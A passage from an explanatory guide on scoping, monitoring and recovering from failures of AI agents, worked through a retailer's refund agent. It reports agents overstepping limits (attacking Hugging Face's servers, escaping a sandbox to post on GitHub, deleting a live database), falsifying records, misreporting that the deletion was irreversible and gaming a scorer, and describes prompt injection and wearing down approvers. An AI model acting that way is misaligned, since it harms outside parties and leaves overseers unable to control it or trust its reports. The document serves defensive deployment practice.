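The refund desk agent's scope is easy to define because the agent has two tools and one job. A general-purpose agent with a browser might book a venue one day and compare insurance policies the next, so its owner can't list in advance every website and form it will need. If she defines the scope narrowly, the agent will keep stopping to ask for permission, but a scope as broad as "do whatever the task requires" doesn't limit it at all.

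The same difficulty affects rules on human oversight. UK Finance (2025), which represents British banks and other financial firms, says that oversight requirements can seem "fundamentally at odds with agentic AI", because agents are meant to work by themselves. Its members would benefit from lighter requirements, but they are right that a person who has to approve every click does much of the agent's work. The Mills Review, which Britain's financial regulator published in July 2026, predicts that people in finance will gradually move from performing tasks to setting boundaries and granting permissions (TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*).

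One approach is for the agent to propose a plan for a particular task, and for a person to correct and approve it before the agent acts. IMDA recommends letting the person edit the plan in complex cases, because a choice between "yes" and "no" is too crude.

Suppose the retailer learns that a batch of 300 kettles had faulty handles. No scope approved in advance covers mass refunds, so the manager asks a general-purpose agent to deal with the problem.

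1. With access only to read, the agent finds the 300 orders.
2. It proposes to refund $60 on each order to the original card and to email every customer, at a cost of $18,000, by Friday.
3. The manager sees that 40 of the customers have already received a replacement, and removes them. The cost falls to $15,600.
4. Software turns the edited plan into a temporary scope, with 260 order numbers, $60 for each, one email per customer, and an expiry on Friday.
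5. The agent carries out the plan, and the software blocks anything else.

Approving each refund separately, at the clerk's pace of 29 seconds each, would have taken the manager about two hours. She might also have missed the 40 replacements, which are easier to notice when all the orders are in one list.

Step 4 is essential because without it, nothing stops the model from requesting an action that differs from its plan. It is also the hardest step to build for a browser agent, because software can't easily match clicks and keystrokes to an approved action such as "refund order 4471". A deployer may have to give the agent a dedicated payment tool for refunds.

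Plans also go out of date. An agent is useful partly because it can change its approach when a search fails, but if the plan fixed every step, the agent would need new approval for each change. The plan should therefore specify what matters most to the person, such as the recipients, the total cost and any irreversible step, and let the agent choose how to search. Even then, a manager who receives 50 plans a day may approve them as carelessly as a clerk approves drafts.

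Another way to limit an agent whose tasks are unpredictable is to list prohibited actions. Anthropic's classifier comes with more than 20 such rules, including ones against mass deletion and sending internal data to outsiders. This approach interrupts people less, but it permits any action the list's writers did not foresee. It is reasonable for work in a sandbox but a poor choice for an agent that can spend money.

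### A register of agents and their owners

An expiry date is useful only if someone knows that the scope exists. A company that lets every department set up agents can lose track of them, especially after their owners change jobs. IMDA calls this "agent sprawl" and recommends that one central system issue and track every agent's identity and permissions, so that the company can spot anomalies and remove agents it no longer needs. If that system also holds each agent's scope record, its administrator can look up every agent that can make payments, or every scope that expires this week.

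Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published *Our approach to Agentic AI* in November 2026. It sets out what the regulator expects of firms and technology companies that offer agents in financial services. Firms must be able to show how much autonomy their systems have, what risks they create and what controls they need, both in normal operation and under stress (Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*). Senior managers remain responsible even when another company supplies the agent.

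In October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice with AI. According to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), the examples create no new rules, but firms should expect questions about who oversees a system day to day and who is ultimately accountable for it. Mondaq advises firms to map where they use AI, including through suppliers. A register with an owner for every scope would cover much of this. The FCA also expects human oversight and predefined triggers for escalating problems, and considers it poor practice to add governance only after launch (The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026)).

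Many firms' agents still work more like Deployment B than C. In a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 80 per cent of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out (The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026)). The firms took part voluntarily and don't represent the whole sector.

The FCA is also concerned with customers' own agents. A firm should work out how it will recognise such an agent, what the customer has consented to, and what the agent may do, and should consider whether to accept payment instructions from it at all (The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*). The firm therefore needs to check a scope that someone else set. There is no standard way to do this yet, and the FCA plans to work with industry and AI laboratories on a framework for agents' identity and delegated authority.

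The retailer sells kettles, so this guidance doesn't bind its refund desk, but a register would still help. Suppose the refunds manager leaves on the 20th and nobody takes over her scope. The register shows an agent without an owner, and the retailer has about ten days to appoint one. If it doesn't, the approval lapses at the end of the month, the payment software rejects C's requests, and complaints go to the staff queue until a new owner reads and signs the scope.

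## Defining failure modes

A scope limits what Deployment C may do, but C can still make mistakes within it. It can refund a kettle that was never cracked, or refund the same kettle twice. Each of these is a failure mode, a specific way a system can go wrong. The retailer should write down C's failure modes before launch and decide what to do about each.

### What makes a failure mode usable

"The AI may make mistakes" is true of every system and doesn't help anyone prepare. A usable entry gives a cause, an effect, a means of detection, a severity and a response. Here is one for C:

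- Cause: the payment provider pays a refund but its confirmation gets lost, so C treats the payment as failed and requests it again.
- Effect: the customer receives $60 twice.
- Detection: software counts the refunds on each order and sends an alert at the second.
- Severity: at five lost confirmations a day, the retailer loses $300 a day until somebody notices.
- Response: the payments engineer on duty switches off the refund tool.

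The severity depends on how soon the retailer detects the fault. If it compares its payments with its orders only at the end of the month, the same fault costs $9,000. The description of the cause should be specific enough to suggest a fix. The retailer could give each refund a unique reference, so that the provider refuses to pay it a second time. An engineer who knew only that C had "paid twice" might spend days adjusting the model, whose output was reasonable given the information it received.

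The practice of defining failure modes comes from failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list how each part of a system can fail and trace the consequences. In *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, Bryan, Severi and colleagues used this method to draw up Microsoft's first list of failure modes for AI agents.

### What tools add to an assistant's list

A typical list of failure modes for an assistant covers false, biased, harmful and leaked content. An agent can produce all four, often with more serious effects. A false order number can become the input to a payment. Bias can affect who gets paid, for instance if C refuses more complaints from customers who write poor English. An assistant that mishandles data can only reveal it, but an agent can also change it, as IMDA points out. And a model that refuses a request in words may still carry it out with a tool.

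Tools also add failures that an output-only system can't have:

- The agent chooses the wrong tool, or gives the right tool the wrong input. A call to a tool that doesn't exist usually just produces an error, but a valid order number for the wrong order can pass every check.
- It acts outside its scope.
- It repeats an action that has already succeeded.
- It misuses a tool because an outsider's text misled it.
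- It disrupts a connected system, for example by deleting working code or sending more requests than the system can handle.
- It carries one mistake through later steps. In IMDA's example, an invented stock figure causes later steps to order far too much or too little.

Only the fourth of these requires an attacker. Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* describes how an AI coding agent deleted a live database in July 2025, during a change freeze and despite repeated instructions not to make changes. The agent then wrongly reported that the deletion was irreversible. This second failure was only a false statement, which an assistant could also make, but it could have discouraged the owner from trying to restore the data. A deployer should therefore check the affected system itself rather than rely on the agent's account.

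Checking the final result isn't always enough either. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) note that ordinary programs often stop with an error at the point of failure, while an agent can fail without an error and continue. They recommend examining the trajectory, the full record of an agent's reasoning, tool calls and results. If C refunds the right amount for the wrong reason, such as a misread delivery date, the payment will look normal and only the trajectory will show the mistake.

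### Three published lists

A retailer can start from published lists of failures, but these sort failures in different ways. IMDA sorts them by outcome into five types: erroneous actions, unauthorised actions, biased or unfair actions, data breaches, and disruption to connected systems. It treats failures among several agents separately. For instance, a support agent may offer refunds to close complaints quickly while a revenue agent blocks the large ones. Each agent does its own job correctly, but some customers don't receive the refunds they were promised.

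The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sort mainly by where the trouble starts:

- Privilege risks come from giving an agent too much access.
- Design and configuration risks come from poor setup, such as checking permissions only when the system starts.
- Behaviour risks include meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. An agent told to keep a server running might disable security updates because they require a restart.
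- Structural risks come from the connections between agents and tools, where one agent may accept another's invented output as true.
- Accountability risks make it hard to establish what caused an action.

These classes overlap. In the agencies' scenario about a customer support system, the organisation adds an outside scheduling component without properly reviewing its access. An attacker takes over the component, the support agent keeps using old permission decisions, and weak separation between systems lets the attacker reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies classify this under design and configuration, but it also involves excessive privilege and structure. If a deployer assigns each class to a different team, no team may own the whole problem.

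Microsoft's first list, from April 2025, sorted 27 failure modes by whether they were new with agents or already existed in other AI systems, and by whether they concerned security or safety. Safety here covers harm to users or society, such as worse service for one group. The current version, in Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), has seven more categories. Microsoft added them after its red team, staff who attack systems to find their weaknesses, spent a year testing agents in use.

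| New category | How it could arise |
|---|---|
| Supply chain compromise | An outside component contains written instructions that change the agent's behaviour |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that seem to fit the task redirect the agent's goal |
| Trust escalation between agents | A compromised agent claims permissions it doesn't have, and another agent accepts the claim |
| Visual attack | An image or screen contains instructions that people can't see |
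| Session contamination | Material from early in a session biases later steps |
| Abuse of MCP or plugins | A malicious tool provider exploits the trust built into the connection |
| Disclosure of capabilities | The agent reveals its tools, instructions or approval rules |

Failures in the last category can be more serious in an agent than in an assistant. If a chatbot reveals its instructions, the company is mostly embarrassed, but if C reveals that refunds of up to $100 need no approval, dishonest customers can keep their claims within that limit to avoid review.

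Microsoft's testers succeeded most consistently at getting around human approval. They wore reviewers down with requests, or split a harmful action into steps that each looked harmless. Microsoft describes the frequency as "very high" but gives no counts in its announcement. The tests also favour failures that an attacker can cause, and nearly all seven additions are of this kind. This makes the tests a poor guide to ordinary mistakes, which cause most of the retailer's 20 wrong refunds a day.

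The table below classifies three failures at the refund desk under each list.

| Failure | IMDA | The six agencies | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction hidden in a customer's receipt makes C approve a false claim | Unauthorised action, because it breaks the refund policy | Behaviour | Prompt injection, and perhaps goal hijacking |
| C pays twice after a confirmation gets lost | Erroneous action | Design or structure | No close match |
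| Nobody can tell which of two agents booked a courier twice | Erroneous action, which covers the booking but not the missing explanation | Accountability | Insufficient transparency and accountability |

IMDA's list is most useful for filling in the effect of a failure mode, and the other two for finding its cause. None of them can supply the severity or the response, which depend on the retailer's prices, limits and staff. Microsoft suggests asking whether each category can occur in one's own system, under what conditions, and whether any control would detect or prevent it. For C, this rules out visual attacks on screens as long as it has no browser.

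### How errors compound

If each step succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, the chance that all n steps succeed is pⁿ.

| Reliability of each step | 5 steps | 50 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% | 61% |

C needs only a handful of steps for a refund, so the accumulation of errors across steps matters less for C than for an agent that works for hours. For long tasks, small improvements in the reliability of each step help a lot. At 99 per cent reliability per step, the chance of a flawless run falls to one half after about 69 steps, and at 99.5 per cent after about 138. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) builds on this by dividing a task into the smallest possible pieces and correcting errors along the way. Without correction, a million flawless steps would be practically impossible even at 99.99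 per cent reliability. Judging whether a customer is telling the truth is harder to divide into small pieces.

The formula treats every error as final, but agents sometimes correct themselves. If an agent fixes a share r of its mistakes, the chance that a step ends correctly rises from p to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − r). If p is 0.99 and r is 0.5, the agent has a 78 per cent chance of completing 50 steps without a lasting error, compared with 61 per cent if it fixes none of its mistakes.

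In practice r may be much lower. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that models don't reliably improve their reasoning without external feedback, and can make it worse. In one comparison it cites, the strongest of three models was right 94 per cent of the time at first but corrected only 16.7 per cent of its errors. GPT-3.5, which started at 66 per cent, corrected 26.8 per cent. Perhaps the strongest model's few errors were harder to correct. If r were 16.7 per cent, the success rate over 50 steps would rise only from 61 to 66 per cent.

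Those models are old, and an agent with tools often has evidence beyond its own judgment, such as a failed search. But if C finds the wrong order, the database still returns a valid record, and nothing prompts C to reconsider.

Errors also aren't independent, because an early mistake changes the information on which the agent bases its later steps (*LLM agents security duality*, 2026). *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) examined failed runs on three agent tests and estimated that this kind of effect appeared in roughly 20 per cent of failures on general research questions, 33 per cent in simulated online shopping and 48 per cent in simulated household tasks. These estimates are rough because judging which steps are wrong in such tasks is partly a matter of opinion.

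Suppose C handles 100 batches of 50 refunds and gets 1 per cent wrong, or 50 in total. If the errors are independent, about 40 of the batches will contain at least one. But if C has misread a new rule on clearance goods, and all the clearance goods arrive in one batch, all 50 errors could fall in that batch, leaving the other 99 with none. The formula would then overstate the risk in a typical batch and greatly understate it in the worst one.

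Correlated errors also weaken some checks. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that redundant agents check one another's outputs. If the second agent uses the same model and reads the same policy, it may misread the clearance rule in the same way. A check by a clerk or a fixed rule is less likely to repeat the mistake.

### A failure table for Deployment C

The retailer's table could start with these six failure modes. The severity column gives the likely scale of the harm before anyone responds.

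| Failure mode and cause | Effect | Detection | Severity | First response | Also in A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice, because the policy text is out of date | Customers rely on a false answer | Staff check a sample of answers against the current policy | Small for one customer, but hundreds may get the same answer | The refunds manager replaces the text | Yes |
| Unfair refusals, because the model misjudges poor English | Customers lose refunds they are due | Staff decide a sample of refused claims again | $60 for each customer, and it never appears in the refund total | The refunds manager sends all refusals to staff | Yes, as wrong advice |
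| Refunds for undamaged goods, because the model misjudges claims | The retailer pays money it doesn't owe | Staff review 50 decisions a day | $1,200 a day | The refunds manager lowers the limit per refund | No |
| Repeated refunds, after lost confirmations | Customers receive the money twice | Software counts refunds per order | $300 a day | The payments engineer switches off the refund tool | No |
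| Misuse through injected text in a receipt | C approves false claims | Approvals with attachments rise sharply | Up to $70,000 a day, C's limit | The security lead suspends C's credential | Partly; it can distort advice but not pay |
| Overload, because C keeps retrying while the payment provider is slow | The provider blocks the retailer, and no refunds go out | Software counts failed requests | Up to 1,000 customers wait for each day it lasts | The payments engineer pauses C and sends complaints to staff | No |

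The first two rows and part of the fifth also apply to Deployment A. Its failures usually cost less but may be harder to find. When C issues a wrong refund, staff can compare the payment record with the order. A wrong answer from A leaves only a conversation, and the customer may never mention it again.

Each detection method also needs a threshold. If staff review 50 of C's decisions a day, they should expect about seven wrong refunds a week, because C wrongly grants 2 per cent of requests. An alert set at eight would go off in about two in five normal weeks, and staff would soon ignore it. An alert set at 15 would rarely go off by mistake, but if C's error rate doubled, it would miss the change in more than half of weeks. The retailer can review more decisions or accept slower detection.

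Some rows also need deliberate testing. To find out whether C pays twice, an engineer has to simulate a lost confirmation, since one may not occur in an ordinary test. Huo and colleagues report that the software for building agents rarely supports this kind of test. In the open-source agent projects they cite, only about 7 to 8 per cent of tests covered qualities such as security, performance or fault tolerance.

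### The Hugging Face incident

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 went far outside their scope. OpenAI was testing them with ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can break into a target program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack.

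OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and credentials, although no person had told them to attack the company. Several agents noted in their written reasoning that this was probably unauthorised and continued anyway, while others declined to take part. One agent paused over this doubt, then resumed when another agent posted "GO", which the first agent treated as authorisation.

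OpenAI identified four patterns behind the behaviour: seeking a high score by unintended means, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting other agents' goals. Of the test's 898 tasks, the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the board.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. The agents had found a way to produce correct answers within hours, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

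METR also found that agents had created false records in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined, all of them small-scale. An investigator who relies on an agent's own record therefore needs to know whether the agent could alter it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise running agents where they can't write to the logs.

For its investigation, METR had about 1,300 very long transcripts and left much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that any removal important to the conclusions is noted in the report. METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response.

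A better failure table might have helped most during the response. One OpenAI team noticed the message board activity and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, responders traced a monitoring alert to agents using a message board, but the on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)). After an outage in early July, the security team repaired the affected service and testing resumed. The leaders of that repair didn't know the board's significance. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only on 20 July.

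OpenAI had detected part of the problem, but nobody had decided in advance how to respond to such an alert. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now requires responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also says that its monitoring of models' written reasoning, which it had not used in these tests, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate afterwards, when it knew what to look for.

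The test conditions make the incident a poor guide to ordinary deployments. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards and asked the agents to break into software. Most of the activity came from an unreleased model and agents using exceptional amounts of reasoning. When OpenAI later ran the test with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software, the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. However, the incident did not depend entirely on an unreleased model. In a summary with the same title as METR's report, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, attributes roughly 5 per cent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol.

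Deployment C has two tools and can't write code, so it could not attack anyone in this way, but it could face a milder version of the same pressure. Suppose the retailer tells C to resolve every complaint and judges it by how many it closes. If a customer complains about an order that isn't on record, C has no proper way to resolve her complaint and might refund a different order of hers to close it. The retailer can avoid this by letting C hand the complaint to staff and counting that as a correct result.

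### Failures that nobody listed

Critics of lists of failure modes can fairly say that the worst failures are the ones nobody thinks of. A list made in June, for example, would almost certainly not have included agents attacking another company to learn how a test scored them. Microsoft's year of testing also supports the critics, since it contradicted some predictions in the first version of its list and revealed failures that version had missed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an agent may combine tools in unexpected sequences and may act differently when given the same prompt twice.

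The general elements were less surprising, because in May the same agencies had warned about agents that satisfy a goal in unintended ways and agents that coordinate through hidden channels, though the second warning concerned an agent that an attacker had compromised. Broad categories can cover more unforeseen failures than specific entries, but they are harder to test for and to make someone responsible for.

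Listing forbidden outcomes as well as failures works better. The agencies recommend explicit "do-not-do" rules, and Thoughtworks recommends a "never" list for every agent in use. C's scope already keeps it from paying a different card by itself, and the retailer might add a rule that no order ever receives more than its purchase price. Software can enforce both limits without anyone predicting why C might break them. The new rule would block the double payment on the kettle whether the cause was a lost confirmation, an injected instruction or something unforeseen.

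The agencies also recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that works backwards from losses. An analyst using it would take the action "pay a refund" and ask how it could cause a loss if C did it wrongly, failed to do it, did it at the wrong time, or continued for too long. The analyst could then identify repeated payments and wrongful refusals as failures without first listing causes.

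Stop conditions cover cases where no single action breaks a rule. The agencies advise that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person by default, and that software automatically restrict an agent's permissions when the agent behaves unexpectedly. C averages about 42 decisions an hour. If the payment software suspended C after 150 refunds in any hour, the 5,000 false claims that arrive overnight would cost at most $9,000, compared with almost $70,000 under the daily limit alone. A fraudster who filed 100 claims an hour could stay below this threshold, and only the daily limit would stop him.

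Forbidden outcomes have weaknesses too. Software can't recognise unfair refusals, so staff still have to review a sample to enforce a rule against them. Enforcement can also fail. The coding agent that deleted the database was under a clear prohibition, but only in its instructions. OpenAI did enforce isolation in software, but its agents got around it through flaws that nobody knew about.

The retailer therefore needs both lists and has to keep adding to the first. The agencies suggest prioritizing reviews of cases in which a safeguard blocked an action or a person refused one. If the payment software rejects a second refund on order 4471, the retailer has lost nothing, and the refunds manager can find out why C requested it and add the cause to the table.

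## Building recovery paths

Some of Deployment C's wrong refunds will be within its scope, so the payment software won't block them and the retailer can only repair the damage afterwards. To do that, the retailer needs a recovery path, a set of prepared steps that stop a failure, undo its effects or compensate for them, and restore the service. How much the retailer can repair depends on reversibility, which means whether someone can undo an action's effects, how much money or effort that takes, and how long it remains possible.

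### What an undo command can restore

A deployer can fully undo some actions, but can undo others only for a limited time or at a cost. For some actions it can only compensate those affected, and some are permanent.

| Action | Reversibility | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a file | Fully undoable | Someone kept the earlier version, and nobody has used the new one yet |
| Deleting a database | Undoable for a time or at a cost | A backup survives, though restoring it loses any changes made since |
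| Paying a refund | Open only to compensation | The retailer can cancel a payment before it goes out, but afterwards has to ask the customer for the money |
| Sending an email | Open to compensation if it was merely wrong, permanent if it revealed something | A second email can correct a date but can't make anyone forget a colleague's salary |
| Disclosing a secret | Permanent | A new password makes the old one useless but doesn't retrieve what a thief has copied |

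*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring something exactly: the deployer has a full record of the earlier state, the deployer has the authority to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed version. Suppose C marks the wrong order as returned. Staff can reinstate the old status because the database keeps it, but if the courier's software has already read the change and sent a van, correcting the record doesn't recall the van.

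Restoring an old version can also do damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, restoring a saved copy always erased any later work by a colleague. Software that merged the two versions kept the later work if it was in a separate paragraph. If both edits were on the same line, the software left the file unchanged for a person to sort out. Recovery also varied by browser and type of text field. Reopening a closed tab brought back unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three did so for a rich-text editor. A deployer therefore has to test each recovery method on its own system.

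Even experts find reversibility hard to judge. In Waghmare and Sufi's draft labels for 536 tools, 333 were classed as having no effect to undo and 115 as irreversible. When one of the two reviewed a sample with suggestions from an AI system, the reviewer agreed with only 75 of 148 labels and put 67 of the other 73 tools in a less reversible class. This is a reason for caution about figures such as Anthropic's 0.8 per cent for irreversible actions, which rest on similar judgments.

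*Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that developers can always delete the latest part of an agent's context but can only partly reverse its changes to the outside world. If the retailer deletes the conversation in which C approved a refund, the customer still has the money, and C may pay her again.

### Repair after a wrong answer

Deployment A changes no records, so the retailer has nothing to restore when A gives a wrong answer. Suppose A has told customers that they can return clearance goods, which the policy forbids. The retailer would take three steps:

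1. Correction: it fixes the policy text and asks A the same question again.
2. Notice: it searches the stored conversations for customers who got the wrong answer, and writes to them.
3. Redress: it compensates those who relied on the answer, as Air Canada had to compensate Jake Moffatt.

If A gives a customer a wrong answer, telling her the next day can still prevent harm, because she may not have bought the kettle yet. If C makes the same mistake, the money is gone before anyone can warn her. But C leaves a list of payments, while A's conversations don't show which customers acted on its answers, so the retailer may have to wait for them to come forward.

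### From preview to fallback

Suppose C misreads the clearance rule and starts refunding final-sale goods. The retailer can prepare for this at several points, beginning before any money moves.

A preview shows what an action would change. It is most useful for commands that affect many records at once, because "delete old test orders" looks harmless until the preview lists 40,000 orders. The preview should come from the software that will carry out the command, since the model's own description of the change may be wrong. Like a dry run, a preview wouldn't reveal that C had misread the clearance rule.

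Delayed commitment leaves time between the decision and its effect. Software puts the refund in an outbox, a list of actions that are ready but not yet sent, and releases it after a check or a fixed period. *Atomix* (2026) extends this technique from databases to emails and physical actions. A timer makes Deployment C safer because C would otherwise pay refunds at once, but the timer in Deployment B reduced safety by paying refunds that a clerk was supposed to approve.

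The retailer can protect its own records by saving a snapshot, a copy of the data at one moment, before C changes anything. C's credential must not allow it to delete the copy, or one mistaken command could destroy both the records and the copy. Staff should occasionally restore a snapshot to a test system to check that it works and see how long the process takes. In a real recovery, they should restore only the records C changed, because restoring the whole database would erase every order placed since the snapshot.

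When the retailer can't restore the earlier state, it can use a compensating transaction, a further action that offsets the first. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes the older database technique behind this, the saga, which splits a long task into small steps and pairs each with an operation that undoes it. If a step fails, software runs the undoing operations for the completed steps in reverse order. C might handle a return like this:

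| Step | Compensating operation |
|---|---|
| Mark the order as returned | Reinstate the earlier status |
| Book a courier | Cancel the booking |
| Pay the customer $60 | Ask her to send it back |

If the payment fails, the software cancels the courier and then restores the status. The payment comes last because its compensating operation is the least reliable. The software also has to save the booking number so that it can cancel the courier. An agent that is only prompted to recover has to infer such details from the conversation and the tools' descriptions. Newer systems prepare more carefully. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM has compensating actions ready before the work begins, and STRATUS records its actions so that a separate "undo agent" can reverse them.

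Few researchers have built such tools. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and other state over time, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. It found none that measured how well a system can undo its tools' effects after the agent loses its authority. That gap affects any deployer that revokes a credential in an emergency. Revoking C's credential stops C, and any helper using it, from making new payments, but it also stops C from cancelling its own courier bookings, so staff need a separate account for repairs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies also recommend credentials that expire when a job is complete, which limits the harm if nobody remembers to revoke one.

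A stop must cover queued work too. If C's refunds wait in the outbox for 24 hours, about 1,000 will be there when someone switches off the model, and the release program will keep paying them. The stop should therefore freeze the outbox first. Staff then check with the payment provider about any request that was sent but not confirmed, and release or cancel the refunds still in the outbox.

To decide which refunds to cancel, they need a log of what C read (including the version of the policy), what it requested, and what the provider did. They can then use the log to search for every refund on clearance goods. The agencies advise organisations to hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

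Customers will keep complaining in the meantime. At five minutes each, 1,000 decisions a day would take about 83 hours of staff time, more than ten people's work. The agencies recommend "graceful degradation", in which a system keeps some functions when others fail. The retailer could switch C to B's role, so it only drafts refunds. But the model would misread the clearance rule in its drafts as well, so staff should handle complaints involving that rule themselves and let the model draft the others.

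### Cordon: staging a whole task

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these mechanisms in one system. In the paper's example, an agent investigating a computer outage reads logs that happen to contain a secret key, summarises them, writes a note, and prepares a Slack message to the team. Each step is routine, but together they could send the key to people who shouldn't have it. Cordon therefore treats the whole task as one transaction.

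1. The agent's changes to files go into a shadow copy. The agent can build on them, but the real files stay as they were.
2. Messages and other outside actions wait in an outbox.
3. Software records which earlier results each step used, so it can trace the Slack message back to the log containing the key.
4. Before anything takes effect, the software checks the whole task against the user's permission and the company's policy. If the task passes, the software updates the real files and releases the outbox. If not, it discards both sets of changes.
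5. A recovery log records how far the process got, so that the software doesn't send a message twice after a crash.

Chen and colleagues wrote 45 tasks that each led to a risky action. An ordinary agent carried out the action in all 45. Stand-ins for existing defences stopped 14 in time and detected another five only afterwards, while Cordon stopped all 45. They also ran 15 trials in which an agent took a bad step and had to recover. Cordon rolled back in a median of about four milliseconds, left no differences in the files, and allowed the task to resume every time. Two standard commands in Git, a program that tracks versions of code, typically left 73 differences, and the task could never resume. A more thorough Git cleanup worked in 12 of the 15 trials.

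Cordon lengthened the average task from 26 seconds to 31 when a person approved every flagged action. On two standard sets of harmless tasks, agents succeeded about as often with Cordon as without it.

The score of 45 out of 45 is less impressive than it looks, because Chen and colleagues built the tasks around five kinds of risk that Cordon is designed to detect. All the runs used one model. The recovery trials are better evidence, since they compare the files before and after. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Cordon covers only tools whose effects it can observe, and that it can't undo an outside action after release. At the refund desk, it could stop a payment to a stranger's card, but it would probably let through a refund for an undamaged kettle, as the payment provider would.

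### Three days of wrong refunds

The loss from a failure grows with every day it continues:

wrong payments before detection = daily volume × error rate × days of delay

If the misread clearance rule causes all of C's wrong refunds and staff discover it after three days, C will have made 1,000 × 0.02 × 3 = 60 wrong payments, worth $3,600. The delay lasts until somebody stops the payments, so an alert that nobody acts on doesn't shorten it, as OpenAI found before the attack on Hugging Face.

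| | Wrong refunds paid | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery after three days, no hold | 60 | $3,600 |
| Discovery after three days, 24-hour hold | 40 | $2,400 |
| Daily audit, no hold | Up to 20 | Up to $1,200 |
| Daily audit and a hold that outlasts it | 0 | $0 |

The hold lets staff stop the last day's refunds, which are still in the outbox when they discover the fault. The audit reduces the delay to a day at most. Together they can prevent the whole loss if the audit finishes before the oldest refund goes out. If the audit takes two hours, the hold must last at least 26 hours.

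The table also assumes that the audit finds all 20 errors. If staff check 50 of the day's 1,000 decisions, their sample will include at least one wrong refund on only about 64 per cent of days. One may be enough when the errors have a common cause, because staff can then search for every refund on clearance goods. If the 20 errors are unrelated misjudgments, staff would have to check all 1,000 decisions. At five minutes each and $20 an hour, the check would cost about $1,667 and save $1,200.

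A hold is therefore a poor remedy for C's everyday mistakes, but a good one for a sudden surge of false claims or a fault with a pattern. The 5,000 false claims that arrive overnight would still be in the outbox in the morning. However, a hold also makes every honest customer wait an extra day for her money.

### The Replit deletion

The coding agent that deleted a live database during a change freeze in July 2025 was Replit's, a service that writes and runs software for its users. The database belonged to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, an online community for people building software businesses, according to a report preserved in the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). On 18 July, Lemkin posted that the agent had deleted his entire production database.

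When Lemkin tried to get the data back, the agent told him that Replit's rollback did not cover databases and that it had destroyed every version. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked, according to his posts, which LatestLY reproduces. Fortune (2025) also reports that he recovered the data, but describes the recovery as manual. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already stated that a rollback included database changes.

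Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable". He offered Lemkin a refund, according to SFist (2025). Over the weekend, Replit began automatically separating users' development databases from their production databases. Masad also announced better rollback and a "planning-only" mode, which lets users work out changes with the agent without risking live code.

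The separation is the most valuable of these changes because it doesn't rely on the agent following instructions. Lemkin already had a rule requiring the agent to show every proposed change before making it, but nothing enforced it. The agent's later statement that it had "panicked" doesn't help identify the cause, because a model can produce a plausible confession as easily as a false claim about backups. The customer needed a recovery guide written by people and someone to call who knew how the backups worked.

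### Withdrawing a model and bringing it back

Sometimes the operator has to withdraw the agent. The six cyber agencies advise organisations to keep earlier versions of an agent, so they can return to one known to behave well when a newer one becomes unpredictable. As a milder step, they suggest reducing an agent's access and autonomy after a failure. Neither measure repairs what the agent has already done. If the retailer goes back to last month's C, that stops the wrong refunds but doesn't recover the money already paid out.

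OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how the company withdrew a model that was built to work alone for very long periods and was in limited internal use. In one test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions called for posting them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. After about an hour, the model found a weakness in its sandbox and posted the results to GitHub. In another task, it got a credential past a security scanner while trying to obtain other systems' private solutions.

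OpenAI paused access to the model and then prepared its return.

1. It turned the failures it had seen into new tests.
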